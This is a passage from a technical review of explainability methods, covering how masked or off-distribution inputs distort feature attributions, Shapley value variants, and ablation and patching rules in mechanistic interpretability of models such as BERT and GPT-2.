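Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem for explanations, but they reject Hooker and colleagues' reason. They argue that, for a single trained model, the change in the input fully accounts for the change in the output. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

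Their own argument is that an importance score based on unfamiliar inputs misleads its readers even when the calculation is correct. They say people expect the score to reflect what the model has learned, not the random seed or the "model prior", meaning the model's tendencies before it learned from the data. Both factors have more influence on unfamiliar inputs. They call the resulting explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. The same argument applies to the metrics researchers use to judge explanations, since those also compare outputs on altered inputs.

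This argument is harder to answer than Hooker and colleagues' because it does not require splitting a change in output into two causes. But it depends on a claim about what readers expect, which Hase and colleagues propose without a survey. They accept that different groups may read importance scores differently. An engineer who knows that a score of 0.4 is the difference between two runs, for example, has not been misled. Seeds also affect predictions on familiar inputs, so the argument is about degree.

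### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues first tested how well ordinary models cope with different replacement rules. They took BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained to fill in masked words, and adapted them to two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They trained ten copies with different seeds for each model and task. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens under five replacement rules and measured accuracy, assuming that models make fewer errors on more familiar kinds of input.

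The two best rules were blocking the network's attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token. The better of these two had a largest lead over the third-best rule of 1.61 to 5.48 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Replacing tokens with a vector of zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. Deleting tokens and closing the gap was also worse, by up to 4.72 points in one comparison. The fifth rule, averaging the model's predictions over words that another language model proposed for the gaps, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best.

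The poor result for the fifth rule is surprising because that rule produces the most natural text. Some of the gap may come from the experiment's design. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers took a majority vote over ten random choices of which tokens to remove for the other four rules, but used only one choice for the fifth because it was so slow. Invented words can also change a passage's meaning, so an accurate reader would sometimes give a different answer, which makes accuracy an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. *ICE* (2026), a later study of explanations for language models, concludes that measured faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model does, depends on how the researcher removes tokens. It adds that realistic replacements may preserve some of the information they were meant to remove.

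Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training as a solution. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same correct label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They trained ten BERT models on SNLI this way for each of the four rules other than the slow one. Accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules almost disappeared.

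They also trained ten standard models and ten counterfactually trained models on each of six datasets and compared the explanations using two scores. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the model loses in its original answer when the researcher removes the tokens that an explanation marks as important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much confidence it loses when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. The explanations come from a random search, which tries many sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. The table gives accuracy in percent and both scores in percentage points, with standard training first and counterfactual training second in each cell.

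| Dataset | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | 87.36 → 84.63 | −1.54 → 15.38 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | 55.78 → 31.62 | −0.58 → −2.51 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | 42.81 → 26.48 | −17.05 → −12.69 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | 32.47 → 18.84 | −1.51 → −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | 35.29 → 22.19 | −7.42 → −5.97 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | 56.11 → 48.98 | −0.91 → 2.70 |

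Counterfactual training lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on average. Comprehensiveness became worse on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. Sufficiency became 16.92 points worse on SNLI and changed much less elsewhere. The negative score for standard models on SNLI means that, on average, they were more confident in their answer when given a well-chosen fragment of the text than when given all of it. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of tokens that drive a model's confidence to an extreme. Kang and colleagues found that predictions usually drift towards a constant guess. The two findings are compatible because a search over many fragments looks for exceptions to the usual pattern, as an adversarial attack does.

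These results show that explanation scores depend heavily on whether the model has trained on masked inputs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the seed, because they are averaged over seeds and so do not show how much a word's importance varies between seeds. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their method removes the influence of the seed and the model prior, and they leave measuring that influence to future work.

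In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the approach by masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. They also added a statistical test of whether the masked inputs produced familiar activations. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar. Across 16 datasets, importance methods that use masking became consistently more faithful.

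In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) moved masking into the original training of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in masked tokens throughout a text. They treat training on the altered inputs as a condition for a faithful explanation, and note that models trained only to predict the next token have no learned equivalent of a missing word. Their own method, which uses Integrated Gradients along a path from the mask token's vector to the real token's vector, does not fully meet this condition. The model trained on both ends of the path, but the points between them are mixtures of the two vectors, which masking whole tokens never produces.

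### Two objections

One objection to retraining is that it tests a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this about ROAR, but reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the original model may not have used those features, or other features may contain the same information.

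Hooker and colleagues illustrate the objection with artificial data in which only four of 16 features contained information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while the accuracy of retrained models did not fall until the informative features began to disappear. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking. But all 16 features also contain a share of the same large random noise, which a model can use the uninformative features to cancel. For example, if x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, a model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, even though x₂ on its own reveals nothing about the signal. The original model's loss of accuracy could therefore correctly indicate that it used those 12 features, while the retrained models learned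 to cancel the noise with the four that remained. ROAR measures which features contain information that a new model could not recover elsewhere, and these can differ from the features the existing model uses.

Counterfactual training also changes the model, but a developer can deploy the changed version, so the explanations describe the model that people use. An auditor who receives a finished model does not have this option. Training a model to guess answers from a twentieth of the words may also lead it to rely on clues it would not need in complete texts.

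The other objection is that off-distribution behaviour is still real behaviour of the model. g returns 5 on the input (1, 0), even if that is an accident of training. Security testers may want to know this, because an attacker can choose unusual inputs. Testing this input may also show something about how g works on its training data. At (1, 1) the extra term 4·x₁·(1 − x₂) is zero only because x₂ equals 1, so in one sense g uses x₂ there and f does not.

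Hase and colleagues can accept all of this, because their complaint is about what a reader infers from the score. A change of 4 is a correct and useful description of how g calculates its output, but it is misleading about the outputs g gives on inputs like its training data, because whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 0 or both 1, g gives the same answers as a function that never uses x₂.

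## Removing input features: masks, blanks and Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each part of an input an importance score, and perturbation-based methods calculate the scores by removing parts, as in the earlier example of masking "superb". Removing one part at a time can miss the importance of parts that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", hiding either word alone may leave the rating unchanged, although hiding both would lower it. Two popular methods, LIME and Shapley values, therefore remove parts in many combinations, and most of the inputs they create are missing far more than one word.

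LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies it to prompts. A program divides the prompt into N sentences and draws random patterns of ones and zeros, where mᵢ = 1 keeps sentence i and mᵢ = 0 deletes it. It runs the language model on each shortened prompt, turns each output into a number, and fits

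output ≈ β₀ + β₁m₁ + … + β_N m_N

The coefficient βᵢ is the importance of sentence i. The fit gives more weight to shortened prompts that are closer to the original. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of 0.25 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.5. Fifteen sentences allow 32,768 patterns, so the program samples at most 1,000 of them.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

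φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the average change in output when feature i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. For two features it reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

and likewise for φ₂. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none. But most models accept only complete inputs, so v(S) has no meaning until the researcher chooses a replacement rule for the unknown features.

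### Blacked-out regions in photographs

Researchers usually remove part of an image by painting it black. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how this affects a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels. They blacked out increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the network's answers. For comparison, they used ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer turns each square of the image into a vector that includes the square's position, so a researcher can drop the vectors for the removed squares instead of painting the squares black.

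When half of each image was blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted from a roughly even spread over the classes to a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues think the network was responding to the masking pattern, which looks a little like a crossword. They call this distortion missingness bias. The ResNet's prediction often changed even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer kept its original prediction until much more of the image was gone, and then usually switched to a related class.

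Kang and colleagues found that predictions drift towards a constant guess. Since ImageNet's classes are roughly balanced, this would suggest something milder for the ResNet. A partly blacked-out photograph, though, seems to contain misleading evidence as well as being unfamiliar.

Jain and colleagues then generated LIME explanations using eight different colours for the removed regions. The ResNet's explanations agreed across colours barely more than random explanations would. The transformer's explanations necessarily agreed perfectly, because dropping a square involves no colour.

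A second test removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the model's answer changed. It compared random rankings with LIME explanations of the model itself, of a copy trained with a different seed and of the other architecture. On the ResNet, all four changed the answer at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanations changed the answer most often, followed by those of the copy. Jain and colleagues attribute much of the ResNet result to bias in the test itself, which also blacks out squares, so the result doesn't quite show that the ResNet's explanations were worthless. When the team retrained the ResNet on images with half the squares removed, its own explanations did better than the rest.

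Retraining hardly changed the transformer, even though its ordinary training had always supplied every square, so images with missing squares were unfamiliar to it too. How badly a model behaves therefore depends on more than how unfamiliar the input is. A transformer takes a set of vectors as input, and it may still handle a smaller set sensibly.

Using a transformer does not help if the researcher still paints regions black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant regions, with the tumour still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

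bias = sum over classes c of p_masked(c) · log(p_masked(c) / p_complete(c))

If a model predicts two classes equally often on complete scans but splits 90 to 10 on masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If it also predicted them equally often on masked scans, the bias would be zero.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its class scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's answer on the complete input as often as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the model or changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, has a built-in way of handling missing values, but using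 it increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

The measure is fairly weak because a model that ignored the image and guessed answers at the right frequencies would also score zero. The correction is also designed to recover the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour itself, which could hide some of the effect an explanation is meant to detect. But the correction did not reduce accuracy, and it improved both the LIME and Shapley value explanations on the brain scans.

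### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

For tables of data, researchers usually fill in an unknown feature with values from other rows and average the model's outputs. Suppose they want to know the output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ is unknown. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, draw x₂ from all rows, whatever their value of x₁. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, draw x₂ only from rows where x₁ is also 1. In symbols, with x_S for the known values and X_R for the remaining features:

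interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The two functions from the previous section, f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 4·x₁·(1 − x₂), show how much this matters. Suppose half the data points are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and we want to explain the output at (1, 1), which is 1 for both functions. With no features known, the average output of each function is ½.

For f, the interventional v(1) is 1, because x₂ makes no difference. To get v(2), the researcher sets x₂ to 1 and averages f over the x₁ values from both rows, which gives ½. For g, v(1) is the average of g(1, 0) = 5 and g(1, 1) = 1, which is 3. The 5 comes from the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. The conditional rule doesn't use it, because every row with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1.

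| | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| g, interventional | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| f, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| g, conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interventional values correctly give x₂ no credit in f, but for g they depend on the number 4, which the data do not constrain. The conditional values do not depend on that number, but they give x₂ half the credit in f, even though f never uses it.

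### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use f with these data to argue against conditional values. If a feature can receive credit without affecting the function, they say, one can't tell from the score what the function depends on. They make a causal argument for the alternative, which separates a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income and age may be related in complicated ways, but anyone can enter a different income and leave the age alone. The entered numbers cause the output, so the effect of one number is what happens to the output when someone sets that number and the others keep their usual distribution. This gives the interventional formula, which requires no knowledge of how income and age influence each other in the world.

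Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised Shapley values for machine learning through their SHAP method, had proposed the conditional version and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is the right quantity, and warn against attempts to "improve" it.

Supporters of conditional values object that the interventional rule creates impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the rule can combine "never married" with "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes the same objection using handwritten digits, where the rule splices pixels from different images. The network predicted sensibly on these splices only when nearly all the pixels came from the original digit. The conditional explanations highlighted the pen strokes more clearly, although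 this does not necessarily make them a more accurate account of the network.

No method can satisfy both sides in every case. On the two-point data, f = x₁ and h = x₂ give the same outputs. A method that runs the model only on inputs from the data gets the same outputs from both functions, so it must give them the same scores. If it also gave no credit to unused features, φ₂ would be zero for f and φ₁ would be zero for h. Because the two functions share the same scores, both scores would then be zero, but they have to add up to ½. Finding out which of two perfectly correlated features a model uses requires changing one without the other, which creates an input the data do not contain.

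Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of Shapley value depends on the question being asked. Their first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

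In the second case, a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug, and cares little about the particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it also gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the ones the lasso kept. The interventional ranking also improved with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, so part of the conditional ranking's advantage came from compensating for the way the lasso selects features.

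Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditional values could help detect bias, since they can give credit to a sensitive feature that the developers excluded but that other features reveal. In their example, conditional values gave credit to body mass index in a model of mortality that did not include it. However, *cc-Shapley* warns that conditional values can produce misleading associations even with two features, and that identifying these requires knowing what causes what in the data.

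The disagreement over v has continued. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of v as "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley methods. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional one. Conditional values use more realistic inputs, but this does not guarantee useful explanations. In an audit with human analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional values made the analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

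### ManifoldShap

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in unknown features by the interventional rule, then discards every combination that falls outside a region Z where natural data are reasonably common:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

The expression do(X_S = x_S) means the researcher sets those features to the given values, as in the interventional rule. Blöbaum and Minorics also wrote the 2019 paper with Janzing, so this is partly a concession to the opposing view.

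If Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), this formula gives f the scores (0.25, 0.25), the same as the conditional values. The formula helps when the unusual combinations are rare but do occur. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 45% of the data, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5%. If Z includes all four points, ManifoldShap gives f the scores (0.5, 0), while the conditional values are (0.3, 0.2). The model's output at (1, 0) is also less arbitrary now, because the training data includes that point.

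Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on a function equal to x₁, with an unused second feature, x₂, whose correlation with x₁ was 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked x₂ first for 4% of the points, compared with more than 30% for conditional Shapley values. They then added 5x₂ to the function, but only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional Shapley values ranked x₂ first for more than half the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%. A developer can exploit this dependence on off-distribution behaviour to mislead an attribution audit.

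A larger Z brings the scores closer to interventional values, and a smaller one makes them less sensitive to behaviour far from the data. The researcher has to choose the size of Z and then estimate the region, usually with a second model. That seems feasible for a table with a few columns, but much harder for text or images.

### Filling gaps with plausible text

In text, a language model can fill a gap with words that suit the context. Input marginalisation does this for one word at a time. It masks the word, asks BERT for replacements, runs the classifier on each version, and averages the outputs according to BERT's probabilities:

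average output = sum over words w of p(w | the other words) · f(text with w in the gap)

The importance of the original word is the log-odds of the classifier's output on the real text minus the log-odds of this average. The method's inventors had reported that it beat replacing words with zeros or an "unknown" token.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) attributed this success to the way the method was tested. The inventors of input marginalisation had scored explanations by replacing the highest-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, which favours a method that also uses BERT. When Pham and colleagues deleted those words instead, input marginalisation came last of four methods, and plain deletion, which the original comparison had not included, came first. The deletion test isn't neutral either, because it favours a method that also deletes words.

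They therefore turned to other measures and found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deleting one word at a time. In ROAR, where lower accuracy is better, accuracy after removing 10% of the words was 74.59% for deletion and 76.22% for input marginalisation. This difference was statistically significant, but those in the other five comparisons were not. Deletion also agreed better overall with the words people had marked as important on all three datasets, but this is weaker evidence because a classifier may rely on words that people would not choose.

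The clearest problem is that a predictable word can score near zero even when the classifier depends on it. One film review calls a small movie "a good stepping stone" for its director, and BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 with "stepping" and 0.5 with any other word. The average output, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is then 0.892, so the word appears to contribute only 0.008 even though replacing it lowers the output by 0.4. BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on the three datasets, so this affects a large share of words. Some of these words' scores stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer.

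Conditional removal has the same consequence for f = x₁. If a researcher hides x₁ at (1, 1) and fills it in from x₂, the filled-in value is always 1, so hiding the only feature f uses doesn't change the output. The result correctly shows that x₁ is redundant given x₂, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the classifier reads.

Filling gaps with realistic text helped more when more of the original was missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, while LIME, which deletes about half the words, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's top suggestions, its explanations improved slightly on every version of ROAR but did not agree better with human judgments.

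Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used generated text to test explanations of autoregressive models, which learn only to predict the next token and normally receive text without gaps. They trained separate language models, called editors, to fill masked positions so that a text fits a given label. An attribution method picks the most important 10% of tokens, and an editor rewrites them to try to change the classifier's answer. If that fails, the share rises in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50%. With a better attribution method, the editor should need to rewrite fewer tokens.

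They also checked how unusual the altered texts were for two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one tuned to follow instructions. An altered text counted as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original reviews. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that were off-distribution, with ranges over three attribution methods (and, in the first row, three editors).

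| Replacement rule | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an editor | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| "Unknown" token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, which attribution methods appeared best also depended on the replacement rule, and only the three editors produced similar rankings. For the fine-tuned model, all the rules produced fairly similar rankings.

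The low percentages for the fine-tuned model are difficult to interpret. Fine-tuning made the model a better classifier, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that it also weakens the general knowledge of language that such a check relies on. If the model rates a row of mask tokens as no more unusual than a film review, it may have learned to handle masks, or it may have become worse at detecting unusual inputs. Training on masked inputs, as Hase and colleagues did, gives a better reason to treat masks as familiar to the model.

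The editor also adds information instead of only removing it. Because it is given a target label, it can replace "superb" with "dreadful", and a changed answer then partly reflects the added evidence. It may also find shortcuts that the classifier responds to. Still, some of the test's results were discouraging for attribution methods. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, did about as well as random selection on the fine-tuned model. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model.

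### Current practice with large language models

Recent studies of large language models use several replacement rules, often without checking how unusual the resulting inputs are for the model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both replace words with a mask token, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand". Both state that this avoids off-distribution artefacts. That is plausible for a model trained with masks, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results suggest that it is not true of instruction-tuned Gemma. Madsen and colleagues say that zero vectors and padding tokens are no better for autoregressive models.

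Other studies test their explanations by removing tokens in different ways. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the highest-ranked tokens with spaces, while *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to up to 20% of the tokens. Scores from these studies are hard to compare, since a method may do well partly because it suits the way tokens are removed. Deleting whole sentences, as in the LIME example, leaves grammatical text, but a prompt without its question or a key definition can still be very unusual.

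Fine-tuning on masked inputs may also work less well for language models than for image classifiers. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions with words masked, the remaining bias was 0.17 on one dataset and 0.15 on the other, compared with less than 0.03 on each of their three image datasets. Their own correction needs the model's scores for each answer, which companies may not provide if they offer the model only through an online service. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2b are small by current standards, and larger models may handle missing words better.

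Random sampling causes a further problem, because a model's responses to the same prompt can differ. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) calculate Shapley values by deleting parts of a prompt and measuring how similar each response is to the response to the full prompt. Their baseline is an empty prompt, to which a language model still responds. If responses vary between runs, the Shapley values may not add up to the difference in value between the full and empty prompts. With two features, for example, v(1), the value of the prompt containing only feature 1, is added in φ₁ and subtracted in φ₂, and the two terms cancel only if both runs give the same value. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the first result for each shortened prompt and reusing it. The scores then add up, but they could still change if the whole calculation were run again with newly sampled responses.

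## Overwriting a model's internal activations

Researchers overwrite activations while a network is running to find out which parts of it a behaviour depends on. As with hiding words in the input, they need a rule for choosing the replacement, but this rule is harder to check. People can see that a sentence with a missing word looks odd, but they can't tell by looking whether a vector of several hundred numbers is one the network would normally produce.

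### Ablation and patching on one pair of prompts

A much-studied example uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Researchers usually measure the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before the softmax, so here

logit difference = score("Mary") − score("John")

A difference of 2.57 makes "Mary" e^2.57 ≈ 13 times as likely as "John".

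To measure an attention head's effect by ablation, a researcher records the logit difference on an ordinary run, then runs the prompt again with the head's output replaced. The measured effect is the drop in logit difference from the first run to the second.

Activation patching needs a second prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the standard set-up, which pairs a clean input with a corrupted one that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes one word, and its answer is "John". Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then reruns the corrupted prompt with one head's output overwritten by its saved value. If the logit difference rises to 1, the head has restored

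(1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4/6 ≈ 67%

of the gap. This direction, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary.

Noising and denoising can give very different results. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a transformer that estimates a galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light by cosmic expansion, which indicates its distance) from brightness measurements and an image. For the corrupted runs, they replaced each galaxy's image with another galaxy's. Noising the second of the network's 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 4% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs, while denoising it restored 54% of the gap. One likely reason is that the saved contribution of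 block 2 was computed from block 1's clean output, so it already contained information from the right image.

Their corrupted runs also show that an impossible combination of real images and real brightness values can reduce accuracy more than removing the image. The model's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was 0.931 with the right image, 0.869 with no image, and −0.127 with another galaxy's image.

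Ablation and patching can also disagree because they measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses an idealised network in which the components' contributions add up. Patching a component changes the readout by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while ablating it removes its whole contribution on one input. Suppose two heads each contribute −1 to the logit difference on the corrupted prompt and +2 on the clean one, and nothing else contributes. The corrupted run gives −2. Ablating either head leaves −1, so the answer is still "John" and the head looks dispensable. Patching either head from the clean run gives −1 + 2 = 1, which flips the answer to "Mary" and makes the head look decisive.

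### Choosing the replacement value

Let a(x) be a component's activation on the input x. The common rules for replacing a(x) rely on different assumptions about how the replacement will affect the later layers.

| Rule | Replacement for a(x) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers treat zero as an absence of information |
| Mean | The average of a over a reference set | Later layers treat the average as neutral |
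| Resampling | a(x′) for a random input x′ | A value from an unrelated input does no harm beyond removing the original |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) plus noise, or a random draw with the natural mean and spread | Noise hides information and adds none |
| Counterfactual | a(x′) for an input x′ matched to x | The two inputs differ only in the information of interest |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the loss lowest | The least damaging constant is the least misleading |

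In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction: deletion, which removes the information in the original activation a(x), and spoofing, which inserts false information. An importance score is meant to measure only deletion. If a head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt whose answer is "Anna", the model loses support for the original answer, "Mary", and also gains support for "Anna". The inserted information may also contradict the outputs of the unchanged components, which can produce later activations that never occurred in training.

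Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant a* that minimizes g(a), the average loss over the task's prompts when the component always outputs a. The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values chosen independently of the prompt x, so the expected loss under each is an average of g over the values it inserts and cannot be below the minimum, g(a*). Any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing, since inserting a* also removes everything specific to x.

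There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the rule with up to 1,000 training steps per component, but measures the loss against the task text instead of the model's original predictions.

For the median component on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If the argument is right, most of the damage measured under the older rules came from spoofing. Li and Janson treated counterfactual ablation, which replaced the names in each prompt with random ones, as the best existing standard. Optimal ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

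The choice of corruption can change where a researcher locates a behaviour. In causal tracing, a researcher corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and restores activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. When the corruption was Gaussian noise, restoring the best group of five attention layers in GPT-2 XL at the last word recovered 20% of the lost probability, and restoring layers in an apparently unimportant stretch still recovered 7% on average. The figures were 43% and 2% when the corruption was an optimal constant.

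Optimal ablation doesn't constrain the constant a* to stay near natural activations, so minimizing the loss may produce an unusual vector. The constant carries no information about the particular prompt, but, like the mean, it can contain information that all the task's prompts share, such as that the answer is a name. A low loss therefore shows that the model can do the task without the component's prompt-specific information, but not necessarily without the component itself.

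### Causal scrubbing

Resampling replaces an activation with one the network produced on another input, but if that input is chosen at random, the replacement may contradict the rest of the run. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022, restricts the choice of input. The researcher first states a hypothesis about what a component's activation depends on, then takes the replacement from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent (summarised in Kousar and Zia, 2026, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*).

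Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a head's output depends only on which name appears twice. To test this, they can replace its output on the original prompt with its output on "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a book to". If the hypothesis is right, the replacement is consistent with the rest of the run, and the logit difference should barely change. If it is wrong, the run may combine activations that contradict each other, and the resulting drop in performance is evidence against the hypothesis.

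Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that create unnatural states on purpose. The size of the drop in performance depends partly on how badly later layers handle the mixed activations, so a nearly correct hypothesis could still fail by a wide margin.

### Does the rule change the conclusion?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for copying "Mary" to the output. When Gong and colleagues zeroed all three, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Earlier research had already identified these eight heads, so they can be used to test any method for finding important components.

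Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. They scored each ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a random backup head outranks a random non-backup head (0.5 for guessing), and repeated the test with four replacement rules. They also tried their own method, which ablates each head with the three main heads working and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

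| Replacement rule | Each head ablated alone | Growth in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampling | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

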